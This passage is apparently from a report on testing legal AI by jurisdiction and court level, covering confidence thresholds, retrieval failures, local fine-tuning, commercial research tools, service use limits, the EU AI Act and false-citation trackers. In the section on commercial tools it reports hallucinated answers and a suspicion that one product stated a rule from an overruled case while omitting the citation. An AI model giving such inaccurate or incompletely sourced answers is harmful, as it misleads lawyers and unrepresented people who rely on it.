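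The confidence score might be the probability the model assigns to its answer, or how often it repeats that answer when asked the same question several times. Testers sort the answers by confidence and calculate the error rate for the most confident 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. Plotting the error rate against the share of questions answered gives a risk–coverage curve. If the confidence score is useful, the error rate falls as the model answers fewer questions.

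One curve for the whole service is not enough. The table shows what might happen if the legal-aid service set a single confidence threshold for model A:

| Stratum | Error rate if it answers everything | Share answered with the threshold | Error rate among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest court | 5% | 90% | 3% |
| Appeal | 15% | 80% | 10% |
| First instance | 35% | 40% | 30% |
| Service's mix | 28.5% | 52.5% | 20.1% |

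The overall error rate falls by 8.4 points, but about 3.6 of those points come only from the model now answering fewer first-instance questions. The 60% of first-instance clients who get no answer have to wait for a lawyer, and the answers the rest receive are still wrong 30% of the time.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that accuracy gaps between groups can widen when older image and text classifiers answer only the questions they are most confident about. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, limiting the model to the half of the questions on which it was most confident raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. On a set of face photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model answered less, because it was most confident about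 its mistakes.

Newer language models also differ greatly in how useful their confidence is. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models on 524 questions covering reasoning and related skills, none specifically legal, and asked the models whether they would keep each answer and bet on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 92.7% of the time overall and 98.7% of the time on the 30% of answers it was most confident about. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept almost every answer, so its confidence did not help separate right answers from wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 85.3% overall to 11.3% on the 10% of answers it was most confident about. The model may have misread the instructions for keeping and withdrawing answers, but a service that used its stated confidence to select answers would still have selected mostly wrong ones.

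Even Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers in one of the six groups of questions. This result is uncertain because the group had only 72 questions and probably few errors, but it is a reason to check confidence separately in each stratum. Lower courts need particular attention, since the older models in the US federal case law test were overconfident.

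One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each stratum. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, using multiple-choice science questions and a maximum error rate of 10%. When the mix of easy and hard questions changed, the error rate with a single threshold exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. In the main experiment, where the mix did not change, Qwen3 4B still exceeded the limit in 11% of trials with a single threshold, but in none of 500 trials with separate thresholds by difficulty. However, the model answered only 48% of the questions with separate thresholds, compared with 85% with a single one.

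Separate thresholds also require more test questions. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate in one stratum is below 10%, the service needs at least 29 answers above the threshold with no errors. To show this for all three strata at once, it needs about 39 in each, or more if there are any errors. It should also choose the thresholds on one set of questions and check them on another, because a threshold fitted to one set will perform better on that set than in use.

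Abstention also affects comparisons between models, because a model that declines most questions can have a low error rate by answering only the easy ones. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares systems at the same coverage. The legal-aid service could do this by adjusting the thresholds until models A and B each answer 40% of the first-instance questions, then comparing their error rates on those answers.

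## What document retrieval and local training repair

A model does not need to remember law that it can look up. Most of the low scores for small jurisdictions come from models working from memory, but many legal products use retrieval. A model that reads the right Idaho statute before answering might do as well as one that learned it in training, and lawyers work in much the same way. Hariri and Ho's results support this view, since retrieval raised scores on unemployment law more in Idaho than in California.

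Document retrieval works only if the database contains the right text, the search finds it, and the model applies it correctly. Any of these can fail, and the first two are more likely to fail where courts and governments put little law online. Developers can also train a model further on local law, but results so far have been mixed.

### How retrieval works and where it fails

A developer collects legal texts, and software splits them into passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, the system searches the index and adds perhaps ten passages to the prompt. The model then writes an answer from the question and the passages. In a research agent, the model writes its own search queries, reads the results and can search again.

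A search cannot find texts that are missing from the collection, such as most County Court decisions in England and Wales and most lower-court judgments in Germany, which the courts do not publish. Other texts are available only in commercial databases, so a developer without a licence must rely on free sources, which have gaps. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, introduced Housing Statute QA, a set of yes/no questions on housing law in more than 50 US states and territories. They took the statutes, mostly in their 2021 versions, from the free website Justia and matched 6,853 questions to a supporting statute, but could not identify one for a second set of 9,297 questions. Some of these failures may come from the matching process, but Zheng and colleagues also note that Justia's coverage of state law is incomplete.

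Even when the statute is in the collection, the search may miss it, because people rarely ask questions in the language of statutes. The overlap in wording between the housing questions and the relevant statutes averaged 0.09 (on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 0.27 in a popular test of general web questions. A standard keyword search put at least one relevant statute in its top ten results for only 41% of the questions. E5-large-v2, a model that searches by meaning, did so for 51%. Both searched only the statutes of the right state, so confusion between states cannot explain the misses.

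Search can be just as difficult in other languages. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a test of Thai law, used a search model chosen for its performance in Thai. When 13 models with downloadable weights used it to search the law in force at the time of each case, it returned the provisions the court had relied on only 48% of the time. Poor search terms may partly explain this, and the English results suggest that language is not the only cause.

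A retrieved passage can match the question closely but have no authority in the user's court. An Ohio judgment about broken boilers may resemble an Oregon tenant's question more than any Oregon judgment does. The developer therefore has to label each text with its jurisdiction, court level and date, and the system has to filter by those labels. For the filter to work, the system also needs the jurisdiction of the user's case.

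A simple formula shows how search and reading combine. Let r be the share of questions for which the search finds the right text, a the model's accuracy with that text, and b its accuracy without it. Then

accuracy = r · a + (1 − r) · b

In an invented example, a model answers 90% of questions correctly with the right text and 50% without it. If the search finds that text for 90% of questions, overall accuracy is 86%. If it finds it for 40%, accuracy is 66%. The gain from better search is limited by how much the text helps. Zheng and colleagues point out that if the right passage raises a model's accuracy by only 20 percentage points, finding it 10 percentage points more often raises overall accuracy by only 2.

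Retrieved statutes raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on Housing Statute QA by 23.5 points, to 71.7%. But the model reached 68.5% without any statutes when the prompt included an outline by GPT-3.5 of the legal issues and the rules that might apply, so the statutes added only about 3 points more than the outline did. GPT-4o mini may have encoded more housing law than its score without either aid suggested, and needed some analysis to use it. A better test of retrieval would compare it with the same model reasoning at length without documents.

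### Commercial research tools in the United States

When legal publishers added language models to their research products, some advertised retrieval as a cure for hallucination. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these products in spring 2024 with 202 questions on US law, many deliberately difficult. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or a false claim that a source supported a statement.

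Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17%, but only about 20% of its answers were accurate. It searched only its publisher's articles on legal practice, and 62% of its answers were incomplete. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval.

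Magesh and colleagues then looked for the causes of each hallucination. Depending on the product, 23% to 38% of the hallucinated answers, or roughly 6% to 8% of all answers, relied at least partly on an authority that did not apply because it came from the wrong jurisdiction or court, concerned the wrong statute, or was no longer good law. In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented a Nevada trial court's standard for awarding legal fees as the standard for appeals.

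Some of these errors were hard to check because Westlaw's product sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. In one answer, the rule came from a Missouri decision that the state's highest court had overruled, and a lawyer who checked every citation would not have found the problem. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the text first and then left out citations to cases that carried a warning flag.

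These rates are dated, because the publishers have had more than two years to change their products. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) is more recent but covers different products. In July 2025, Vals AI put 200 questions from US law firms to Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT with web search. Practising lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. The three legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT. They scored 6 points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of their sources, so their databases seem to have improved the citations more than the answers. Overall scores, which combine accuracy, sources and presentation, were 74% to 78% for the AI products and 69% for the lawyers.

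Fourteen questions required the law of more than one jurisdiction, and scores on these averaged 14 points lower. Only ChatGPT did as well on them as on the others. One question asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The reference answer, from March 2025, was three: Colorado, Maryland and New York. Colorado's repeal of its requirement took effect on 1 July, just as Vals AI began collecting answers. None of the legal products identified Colorado, and Counsel Stack timed out. ChatGPT correctly named the two states whose laws were still in force, but cited only an article.

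The results are less useful to someone worried about a particular court. Each question came with an instruction such as "Search California primary law", so the test does not show whether the products would choose the right jurisdiction themselves. The marking was lenient about authority, since an answer that cited a case from a non-binding jurisdiction could still get two of the three marks for sources, and 87% overall if it was otherwise perfect. Companies could withdraw before publication, and some that had signed up for an earlier version of the research test declined to take part, so the published scores may not represent the market.

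### Research agents on Thai law

*NitiBench+* has the most recent results, from November 2026. Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested 33 models on 500 cases from three of Thailand's higher courts. Each model answered from memory, then with a tool for searching the statutes in force when the court decided the case, and then with the provisions the court had used included in the prompt. Three AI graders marked the answers out of 10 under the Thai bar's official rules.

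| Model | From memory | With search | With the right provisions supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 6.64 | 7.68 | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.90 | 7.28 | 7.69 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.49 | 4.62 | 5.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.17 | 0.96 | 2.57 |

The strongest models no longer depend much on retrieval for Thai statutes. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 provisions from memory, and all of them existed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recalled far less but gained 2.6 points from searching, at a cost of about 2.4 cents per case, which may matter to a small advice centre. It did no better when given the right provisions directly, so better search would probably not help it much.

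Search tools help only models that use them. Twenty-seven models improved with a search tool and six got slightly worse. Four of those six, including Qwen3-8B, never ran a search.

Retrieval cannot repair errors in applying the law to the facts, even with a larger database. In the last column of the table, the models had the court's own provisions in the prompt, but the commercial models still reached a different verdict from the court in 8% to 28% of their answers, and the models with downloadable weights did so in 21% to 61%.

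The absolute scores may be too high, because AI graders in the earlier study of Thai bar essays gave higher marks than the strictest examiner. Comparing the three columns is more reliable, because the same graders marked all three. The test also covers only higher courts and a database of statutes, so it does not show whether an agent could find out how a provincial court usually handles a debt claim.

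### Amended and repealed statutes

A database of current law can lead a model to the wrong answer about a past event. In one Thai case, a woman claimed a lump sum from the social security fund after her sister's death. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the statute did not list siblings as heirs. An amendment added them in 2015, and a model using the current text concluded that she was entitled to the money. Checking the section number would not have caught the error, because the model had the right section.

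To measure this effect, Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave the 13 models with downloadable weights either the current text or the text in force at the time. The current text lowered scores by 0.25 points where the legislature had amended a provision and by 0.79 where it had repealed one. Amendments that changed the relevant rule lowered scores by 0.45 points, while those that changed only the wording did not lower them. The problem is common, since 51% of the 156,650 Thai decisions they examined cite law that has since changed. Part of the remedy is to keep every version of a statute, including repealed ones, and filter the search by date, which raised the agents' scores by 0.11 points on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law.

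*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's predictions change when the law does. The researchers defined 31 types of amendment to criminal provisions, such as widening an offence, adding a condition or raising a sentence. Courts may not yet have decided any cases under a new provision, so the researchers worked out how the outcome should change and compared each model's predictions before and after the amendment. For example, if an amendment limits an offence to public officials, a model that predicted a shopkeeper's conviction under the old law should now predict an acquittal.

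The five models that Han, Yang and colleagues tested did well when the outcome should stay the same and much worse when it should change. The large language models among them adapted better than the others only to changes in sentencing. All five also did better when an amendment was explicit than when it was indirect, which suggests to the researchers that the models may match keywords instead of understanding the provision. An overall pass rate would hide much of this weakness, because a model that ignored every amendment would still pass all the tests in which the outcome should stay the same.

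In the Thai experiment, outdated text hurt the stronger models most, apparently because they relied on it more heavily. This suggests that for newer models, an outdated database could be a greater danger than outdated knowledge from training.

### Training on local law

A developer can fine-tune a model, or train it further on selected examples, instead of having it look up local law for each question. Yang and colleagues compared fine-tuning with retrieval on their questions about China, California and Germany. Their retrieval system identified the jurisdiction and then searched its laws by keyword. Retrieval helped models choose the right answer in some settings, but brought only limited gains in Grounded Joint, the score that combines correct answers with correct citations. Fine-tuning small models on the benchmark's training questions substantially improved their citations while keeping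 their answers accurate. Some matched or beat much larger commercial models at giving answers with the right sources.

This is less impressive than it sounds. On the single-jurisdiction questions, the small model Qwen3-8B already had a Grounded Joint score of 45% without fine-tuning, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's 46%. The training and test questions also seem to cover the same legal issues. Yang and colleagues never split questions about the same facts between training and test, but they chose the main legal sources for each issue and jurisdiction, not for each set of facts. A model could therefore improve its citations a great deal by memorising 165 short lists of provisions, one for each of the 55 issues in each of the three jurisdictions. Testing the fine-tuned models on issues absent from their training would show whether they had learned anything more general.

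Local training did not guarantee good results in the Taiwanese tests by Chen and colleagues. Llama-Taiwan 70B, trained on Taiwanese text, answered 63% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while Llama 3.1 405B, a general model almost six times as large, answered 61%. On the essays, Llama-Taiwan 70B covered 55 marking points fully correctly and the general model covered 21. But the smaller Llama-Taiwan 8B did worst of all 13 models on the essays, and Breeze 7B, also trained on Taiwanese text, came last on the multiple-choice questions.

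Llama-Taiwan 8B led on citations and prison terms, and it also predicted the length of probation to within a year in 60% of cases, compared with 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chen and colleagues suspect memorisation, which is plausible because Taiwan's judiciary publishes its judgments online, but they did not check whether the model's training data included the test cases. Knowing the usual sentence for each offence would also help the model in new cases, whereas remembering individual judgments would not. Testing it on judgments published after its training could show which of these explains its results.

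Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared nine models trained on Thai or legal text with their original versions or close relatives, and found that the training added little legal knowledge. When answering from memory, three of the nine scored about half a point higher out of 10, and the others scored about the same or lower. Training sometimes had a larger effect on how models searched. OpenThai 2.0 Legal stopped using the search tool and scored 0.58 points below its original version when the tool was available. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal showed no more knowledge of Thai law than the original GLM 5.3 Flash, but it searched more often and scored 0.63 points higher with the tool. All the models ran with default settings, and some might do better with instructions written for them. Even so, a buyer should test a "local" or "legal" model against the original, with search switched on.

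### Which errors remain

Retrieval works better than local training for rules the model fails to recall and authorities it makes up, as long as the model searches. It can also prevent many outdated answers and wrong-jurisdiction errors, but only if the database has reliable dates and labels and the user supplies the relevant facts. Local training seems better suited to skills that are hard to look up, such as the usual form of a citation or the way to search a country's legal sources. Neither ensures that the model applies a rule correctly. *JurisBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models did much worse on complete legal tasks than on separate steps, because early errors carried over into later steps.

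Whether a small jurisdiction gains from retrieval depends on how much of its law is online. If a failed search leaves the model no worse off than before, the formula above puts the gain at r · (a − b). Obscure law leaves more room for improvement, because the model knows little of it from memory, but poor digitisation makes the search less likely to succeed. The figures below are invented:

| Jurisdiction | Accuracy from memory | Search finds the right text | Accuracy with the right text | Gain | Final accuracy |
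|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, well digitised | 80% | 90% | 90% | 9 points | 89% |
| Little known, well digitised | 50% | 90% | 90% | 36 points | 86% |
| Little known, poorly digitised | 50% | 20% | 90% | 8 points | 58% |

Retrieval could therefore bring some small jurisdictions close to the large ones while leaving others far behind. Idaho and Thailand resemble the middle row. The Thai agents could search nearly 395,000 dated texts of statutory provisions, which somebody first had to collect and organize. None of these studies tested a country whose statutes and judgments exist mainly on paper, so the last row is a prediction. Local training needs the same texts, so it can't make up for missing ones. In such a country, publishing the law online with reliable dates would probably help more than buying a better model.

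## Setting limits on use by jurisdiction

Whether a model's error rate is acceptable depends partly on whether the user can check its answers. A 10% error rate might be acceptable for a lawyer who checks every answer, but dangerous for a tenant who can't check them. An organisation therefore has to decide, for each stratum of its test, who may use the model's answers and on what conditions.

### Five options

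| Option | Errors it can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open use | None | The user has to spot every error |
| Ask for the jurisdiction first | Wrong guesses about the user's location | The model may not know the local law |
| Answer only with a retrieved local source | Invented and outdated law | The model may misapply the source, or the source may be irrelevant |
| Review by a local lawyer | Most errors, including misapplied rules | Cost and delay |
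| Refusal | All the model's errors | The user may get no help at all |

A service can combine these options, for example by asking for the location and then searching only that jurisdiction's law.

Asking for the user's jurisdiction is easy, but it can make answers more specific. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, gave 23 models 65 scenarios based on US court decisions about people who practised law without a licence. When the prompt included the user's location, 21 of the models gave individual legal advice more often, and the median increase across all 23 was 4.4 percentage points. Specific advice is more useful when it is right but also more harmful when it is wrong, so a service should be wary of inviting questions from places whose law it has not tested its model on.

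A system that requires a local source answers only if its search returns a text with the right jurisdiction and date. That text may still be irrelevant, since the keyword search in the US housing test often missed the right statute even within the right state. The reply should therefore show the passage so that the user or an adviser can check whether it answers the question.

A service that wants to block certain legal questions has to build and test the block itself rather than rely on the model's developer to make the model refuse. In January 2026, Anthropic removed legal advice from the hazards listed in its published principles for Claude. Escher and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5, released that June, gave individual legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5 from 2025. The two models also differ in other ways, so the removal may not explain the whole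 increase.

A refusal should also include somewhere else to get help. In the same audit, 81% of replies suggested a lawyer or legal aid organisation, but the rate fell by a median of 12.6 percentage points between the user's first and second messages. A fixed notice on every reply would prevent this drop.

### From an estimate to a rule

Before it sees the scores, an organisation should set the highest error rate it will accept. It can then compare that limit with the upper end of the margin of error and choose the least restrictive option that passes.

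Suppose the hypothetical legal-aid service will let volunteers pass on answers without review only if the error rate is below 10%. For model A, the 95% intervals for the error rate are 2–11% on the highest court, 9–23% on appeals and 26–45% on first instance. None of the three passes, because even on the highest court, where the model made five errors in 100 questions, the true rate could be as high as 11%. If it also made five errors on another 100 questions about the highest court, the upper end would fall to 9% and the service could allow unreviewed use there, but that would cover only 5% of its clients' questions.

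For appeals and first instance, the service could require a retrieved source and run the test again. It should not reuse the old scores, because they measure the model without that requirement. If the model still fails, a lawyer has to review its answers or it should not give them.

### An eviction deadline, with and without a lawyer

The 10% limit in that example is arbitrary. A better limit would reflect the harm an error does and the cost of finding it. Let e be the model's error rate, H the harm from acting on a wrong answer, c the cost of a check and d the share of errors that the check catches. The expected costs are

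without a check: e · H

with a check: c + (1 − d) · e · H

The check is worthwhile if c is less than d · e · H.

In an invented example, a tenant needs to know the deadline for contesting an eviction. The model gives the wrong deadline 10% of the time, and missing the deadline costs the tenant €4,000. A lawyer can check the answer in ten minutes, which costs €20, and catches 95% of errors. Without the model, the lawyer would spend time worth €40 and be wrong 0.5% of the time. A tenant without a lawyer would need three hours, which we value at €45, to check the answer and would catch only 30% of errors. Without the model, this tenant would miss the deadline 25% of the time.

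| Choice | Expected cost with a lawyer | Expected cost without a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Use the answer unchecked | €400 | €400 |
| Check the answer first | €40 | €325 |
| Do without the model | €60 | €1,000 |

The lawyer should use the model and check its answer. Checking is worthwhile at any error rate above about 0.5%, so the lawyer should still check even with a much better model. The tenant gains little from checking but would be far worse off with no help.

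Whether the service should refuse to answer such tenants depends on where they would go instead. A tenant who reaches a free lawyer has an expected loss of €20, compared with €1,000 for one who does not. If a share s of the tenants would reach a lawyer, the average cost of refusal is s × €20 + (1 − s) × €1,000, which is lower than the €400 cost of open use only if s is above 61%. If requiring a local source cut the error rate to 3%, the expected cost of an answer would be €120, and refusal would be better only if more than about 90% of tenants reached a lawyer.

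The result depends heavily on the error rate. If the 10% came from a test of 100 questions, the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 17%, which puts the break-even share for open use between 80% and 31%. A service considering refusal should therefore find out what happens to the people it turns away and test the model more thoroughly.

### The dispute over limits

The main argument for limits is that people without lawyers have difficulty noticing errors, which is why Dahl and colleagues considered them most at risk. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied 153 Reddit posts by people who had used AI for their own legal problems. Only 17.3% of the posts described an independent check, such as asking a professional, reading an official source or comparing several models, though other posters may have checked without saying so. Comparing models is a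 weak check because they can share a mistake, as 11 of 13 did on the Taiwanese inheritance question.

Escher and colleagues also asked four attorneys to review ten conversations each. The attorneys found that the chatbots often failed to ask for essential facts. For example, several models explained how to stop a foreclosure sale without asking whether the homeowner could afford to keep the house or might do better to sell it. In immigration cases, some suggested steps could have made people more visible to officials seeking to deport them. Following such advice might be worse than doing nothing, whereas in the eviction example a wrong deadline does the same harm as no deadline.

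The argument against limits is that many people have no lawyer. Owens and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, that low-income Americans get too little or no help with 92% of their civil legal problems. Stanford University (2026) estimates that at least one party has no lawyer in about 75% of the 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year. If these figures are a guide, far fewer than 61% of the tenants whom a service turned away would reach a lawyer.

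If a local service refuses to answer a legal question, many people would probably ask a general chatbot instead. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026), Stanford researchers found signs of AI writing in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, filed this year in two California counties. Refusing to answer may therefore only send people to a model that nobody has tested on local law.

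Limits can also serve lawyers' own interests. In Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (2026), the Stanford law professor David Engstrom says licensing protects people from bad legal services, but can restrict access and prop up lawyers' earnings. Arbel (2025) argues in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* that AI may help many more people bring claims, but that the extra cases could make it harder for courts to deliver justice.

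### Do people without lawyers do better with AI?

More people now sue without a lawyer in US federal courts, but it is unclear whether AI has improved their results. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that the self-represented share of non-prisoner civil cases rose from a long-term average of about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) estimates an increase of 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 after allowing for the earlier trend.

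Some of these people might otherwise have hired a lawyer, while others might not have sued. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) reports that after the release of ChatGPT, average quarterly filings by self-represented plaintiffs rose by 2,271, while filings with a lawyer fell by 1,017. If filings with a lawyer would otherwise have stayed level, people who gave up lawyers could account for at most 45% of the increase. This suggests that most of the new self-represented plaintiffs would not otherwise have sued.

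Results for self-represented litigants have changed little. Shah and Levy looked at self-represented cases that ended within 180 days. Judges dismissed 60% of them before capable language models appeared and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, clear losses fell from 19% to 13%, and wins stayed below 1%. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* emphasises the fall in losses and the rise in settlements, but if dismissals also count as losses, the total fell only from 79% to 76%.

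The response also argues that rising household debt and weaker federal enforcement may have driven people to court. This is a fair objection to treating AI as the only cause, but Shah and Levy call their study descriptive and do not claim to measure AI's effect.

Cohen-Sasson flagged complaints whose writing resembled AI text and compared them with the rest. Among complaints not written on a standard court form, the flagged ones contained more legal citations, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged cases that ended in a clear judgment and 8.4% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

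These figures don't show that AI made anyone's case worse. It may have helped people file weak claims that they would otherwise have dropped, and some of the unflagged complaints may have involved AI. Cohen-Sasson adds that being heard by a court can have value even for someone who loses. The studies also leave out people who used AI to settle a dispute or meet a deadline without suing, and they don't check whether the complaints relied on the right jurisdiction's law. Stanford University describes plans to test AI error checks and legal-help referrals in courts, which could provide better evidence.

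For now, refusing to answer any legal questions seems hard to justify where people have no realistic alternative. A service could tell a tenant the deadline, with the official text and the name of a legal aid office, but refuse to draft an immigration application without a lawyer's review. The two cases differ in how much damage a wrong answer could do compared with no answer.

### Recorded false citations

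Matthew Lee, an English barrister, collects UK cases in which somebody cited a false authority and AI may have been involved. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 entries as of 28 October 2026, including confirmed, suspected and disputed uses of AI. People or companies without a lawyer account for 64% of the entries, and lawyers or law firm teams for 18%. The remaining 18% are mixed or unclear.

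Worldwide counts are much larger. Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports 712 decisions, about 90% of them from 2025, in a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. Escher and colleagues cite 2,199 from the same database in October 2026.

These counts are not error rates. The number of incidents recorded in a given period is roughly

N · u · e · d · r

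where N is the number of documents filed, u is the share that people wrote with AI, e is the share of those with a false citation, d is the share of false citations that somebody notices, and r is the share of those that end up in the collection. Only e is an error rate. If the use of AI tripled while e halved, the number of incidents would still rise by half. A running total also never falls, however much models improve.

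Comparisons between courts are just as misleading. Lee classes 17 of the UK entries under the High Court and five under the much busier County Court. County Court judgments rarely reach the public record, so the lower count doesn't mean that documents there are more reliable. The 64% figure also doesn't show that people without lawyers make more errors, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents each group files. Lee warns against using the figures to compare groups.

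The counts also miss most wrong-jurisdiction errors, because the authorities cited are real.

Individual incidents are more useful than the totals because they can show how a safeguard failed. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case in Mississippi, lawyers on both sides together cited at least six invented precedents, according to i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026). The judge removed the lawyers from the case and fined them. Courts normally rely on each side to find the other's mistakes, and that check is much weaker when both sides use AI carelessly.

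### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (2024) sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III includes systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts, and systems used in similar ways in alternative dispute resolution. Article 6(3) exempts some narrow procedural and preparatory tasks. A system that helps a French judge apply the law to a case could therefore be high-risk, but the Lyon advice centre's tool probably would not be, because it helps tenants rather than a court.

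Article 10(4) of the EU AI Act requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to take account of the place and setting in which people will use it, as far as the system's purpose requires. Article 42(1) presumes that a system meets this requirement if its developer trained and tested it on data reflecting that setting. A developer with only German legal data would therefore have trouble relying on the presumption for a system intended for Austrian courts.

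The presumption applies only to the data, not to the system's results. Article 15 separately requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no minimum score. None of these provisions mentions court level, although the "setting" in Articles 10(4) and 42(1) could arguably include it. A court buying such a system should still ask for separate results for its own level.

These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to apply to systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed that date. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

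### Court and professional rules

In the United States, the rules on who may give legal advice can require different limits in different states, even if a model is equally accurate in each. Escher and colleagues explain that people without a licence may generally provide legal information but may not apply the law to someone's situation. The central question in *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI* is whether a chatbot can break this rule. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person.

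US courts also disagree about disclosure. The federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires a disclosure on the first page of any filing prepared with AI, while New York's state courts discourage such requirements. Some courts have banned AI altogether. The R Street Institute, a think tank, counts 38 states in which courts or bar associations have issued rules or guidance on lawyers' use of AI.

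For England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) proposes that lawyers declare some uses of AI, but not uses such as transcription and spell checking. Whittaker's *Court documents and AI* summarises the main test as whether AI generated evidence that the court is asked to rely on. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that, for written arguments, the Council suggests lawyers' existing duties may be enough. The proposed declarations would apply to legal representatives, not to the people without lawyers who make up most of Lee's collection. In *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents*, Weightmans expected the final report later in 2026.

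Israel's Supreme Court applied existing duties in a similar way in February 2025. According to i24NEWS, the court dismissed a petition that cited non-existent rulings and held that using AI does not relieve a lawyer of the duty to check. It imposed no fine because this was the first such case to reach it.

A service may also need to limit what it asks users, because their answers may not be confidential. i24NEWS also describes a ruling by a federal court in New York that a criminal suspect's conversations with Claude were not privileged, so the suspect could not use lawyer–client confidentiality to keep them from prosecutors. Asking for a user's jurisdiction carries little of this risk, but asking about an arrest or an expired visa could expose the user to serious harm. A service should collect such facts only if it can protect them, and should otherwise send the user to a lawyer.

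### When to test again

The service should write down in advance which changes will suspend a permission until it has tested the model again.

A new model needs the full test, including the refusals and any confidence thresholds. Escher and colleagues note that developers retire some models within months and may change the surrounding safeguards without replacing the model. The service should therefore use a fixed version where it can. It could also repeat a small set of questions every week, which might reveal a sudden change but would miss a small fall in accuracy.

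An amended law affects only some strata. On the day a new rule on eviction deadlines takes effect, the service could send all answers about those deadlines to a lawyer, update the reference answers and then retest that stratum. Someone has to be responsible for watching for such changes.

A new user group can make the old rule unsafe even if the model stays the same. If a service opens a lawyers' research tool to tenants, both the questions and the users' ability to spot errors will change. In the eviction example, the share of errors that a check catches falls from 95% to 30%. The service would need new test questions and a new decision about which answers to allow.

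When the database changes, the search needs to be retested as well as the answers. If a publisher withdraws its collection of local judgments, the model may start to rely on what it learned in training or on cases from elsewhere. Adding texts can also cause problems. For example, thousands of new appeal judgments might push the few relevant first-instance ones out of the top ten results.

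## Claims of general legal competence

Organisations that test a model have to describe the results to clients, courts or customers, as do developers when they release a new one. They can easily promise more than the test showed. If a model correctly answered 65 of 100 questions about first-instance cases, calling it "competent in law" goes beyond that result to predict how it will do in every court and country.

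### The 2023 bar exam claim

The best-known general claim dates from March 2023, when OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam with a score in the top 10% of test takers. Many US states use this exam to license lawyers. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* put its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in only the 10th percentile. OpenAI has long since replaced both models, but the dispute over GPT-4's result still shows how much a claim can depend on details missing from the headline.

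GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, with 158 points for the multiple-choice half and 140 for the written half. Most states that use the exam require 270. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, repeated the multiple-choice test and found 75.6% accuracy, compared with 75.7% originally. Martínez accepted that GPT-4 had very probably passed, but not that it had beaten 90% of candidates.

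The exam's organisers publish no percentiles. The figure of 90% roughly matches an Illinois chart for the February exam, but most February candidates are retaking the exam after failing it in July. Against other groups, the same score ranks much lower:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
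| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

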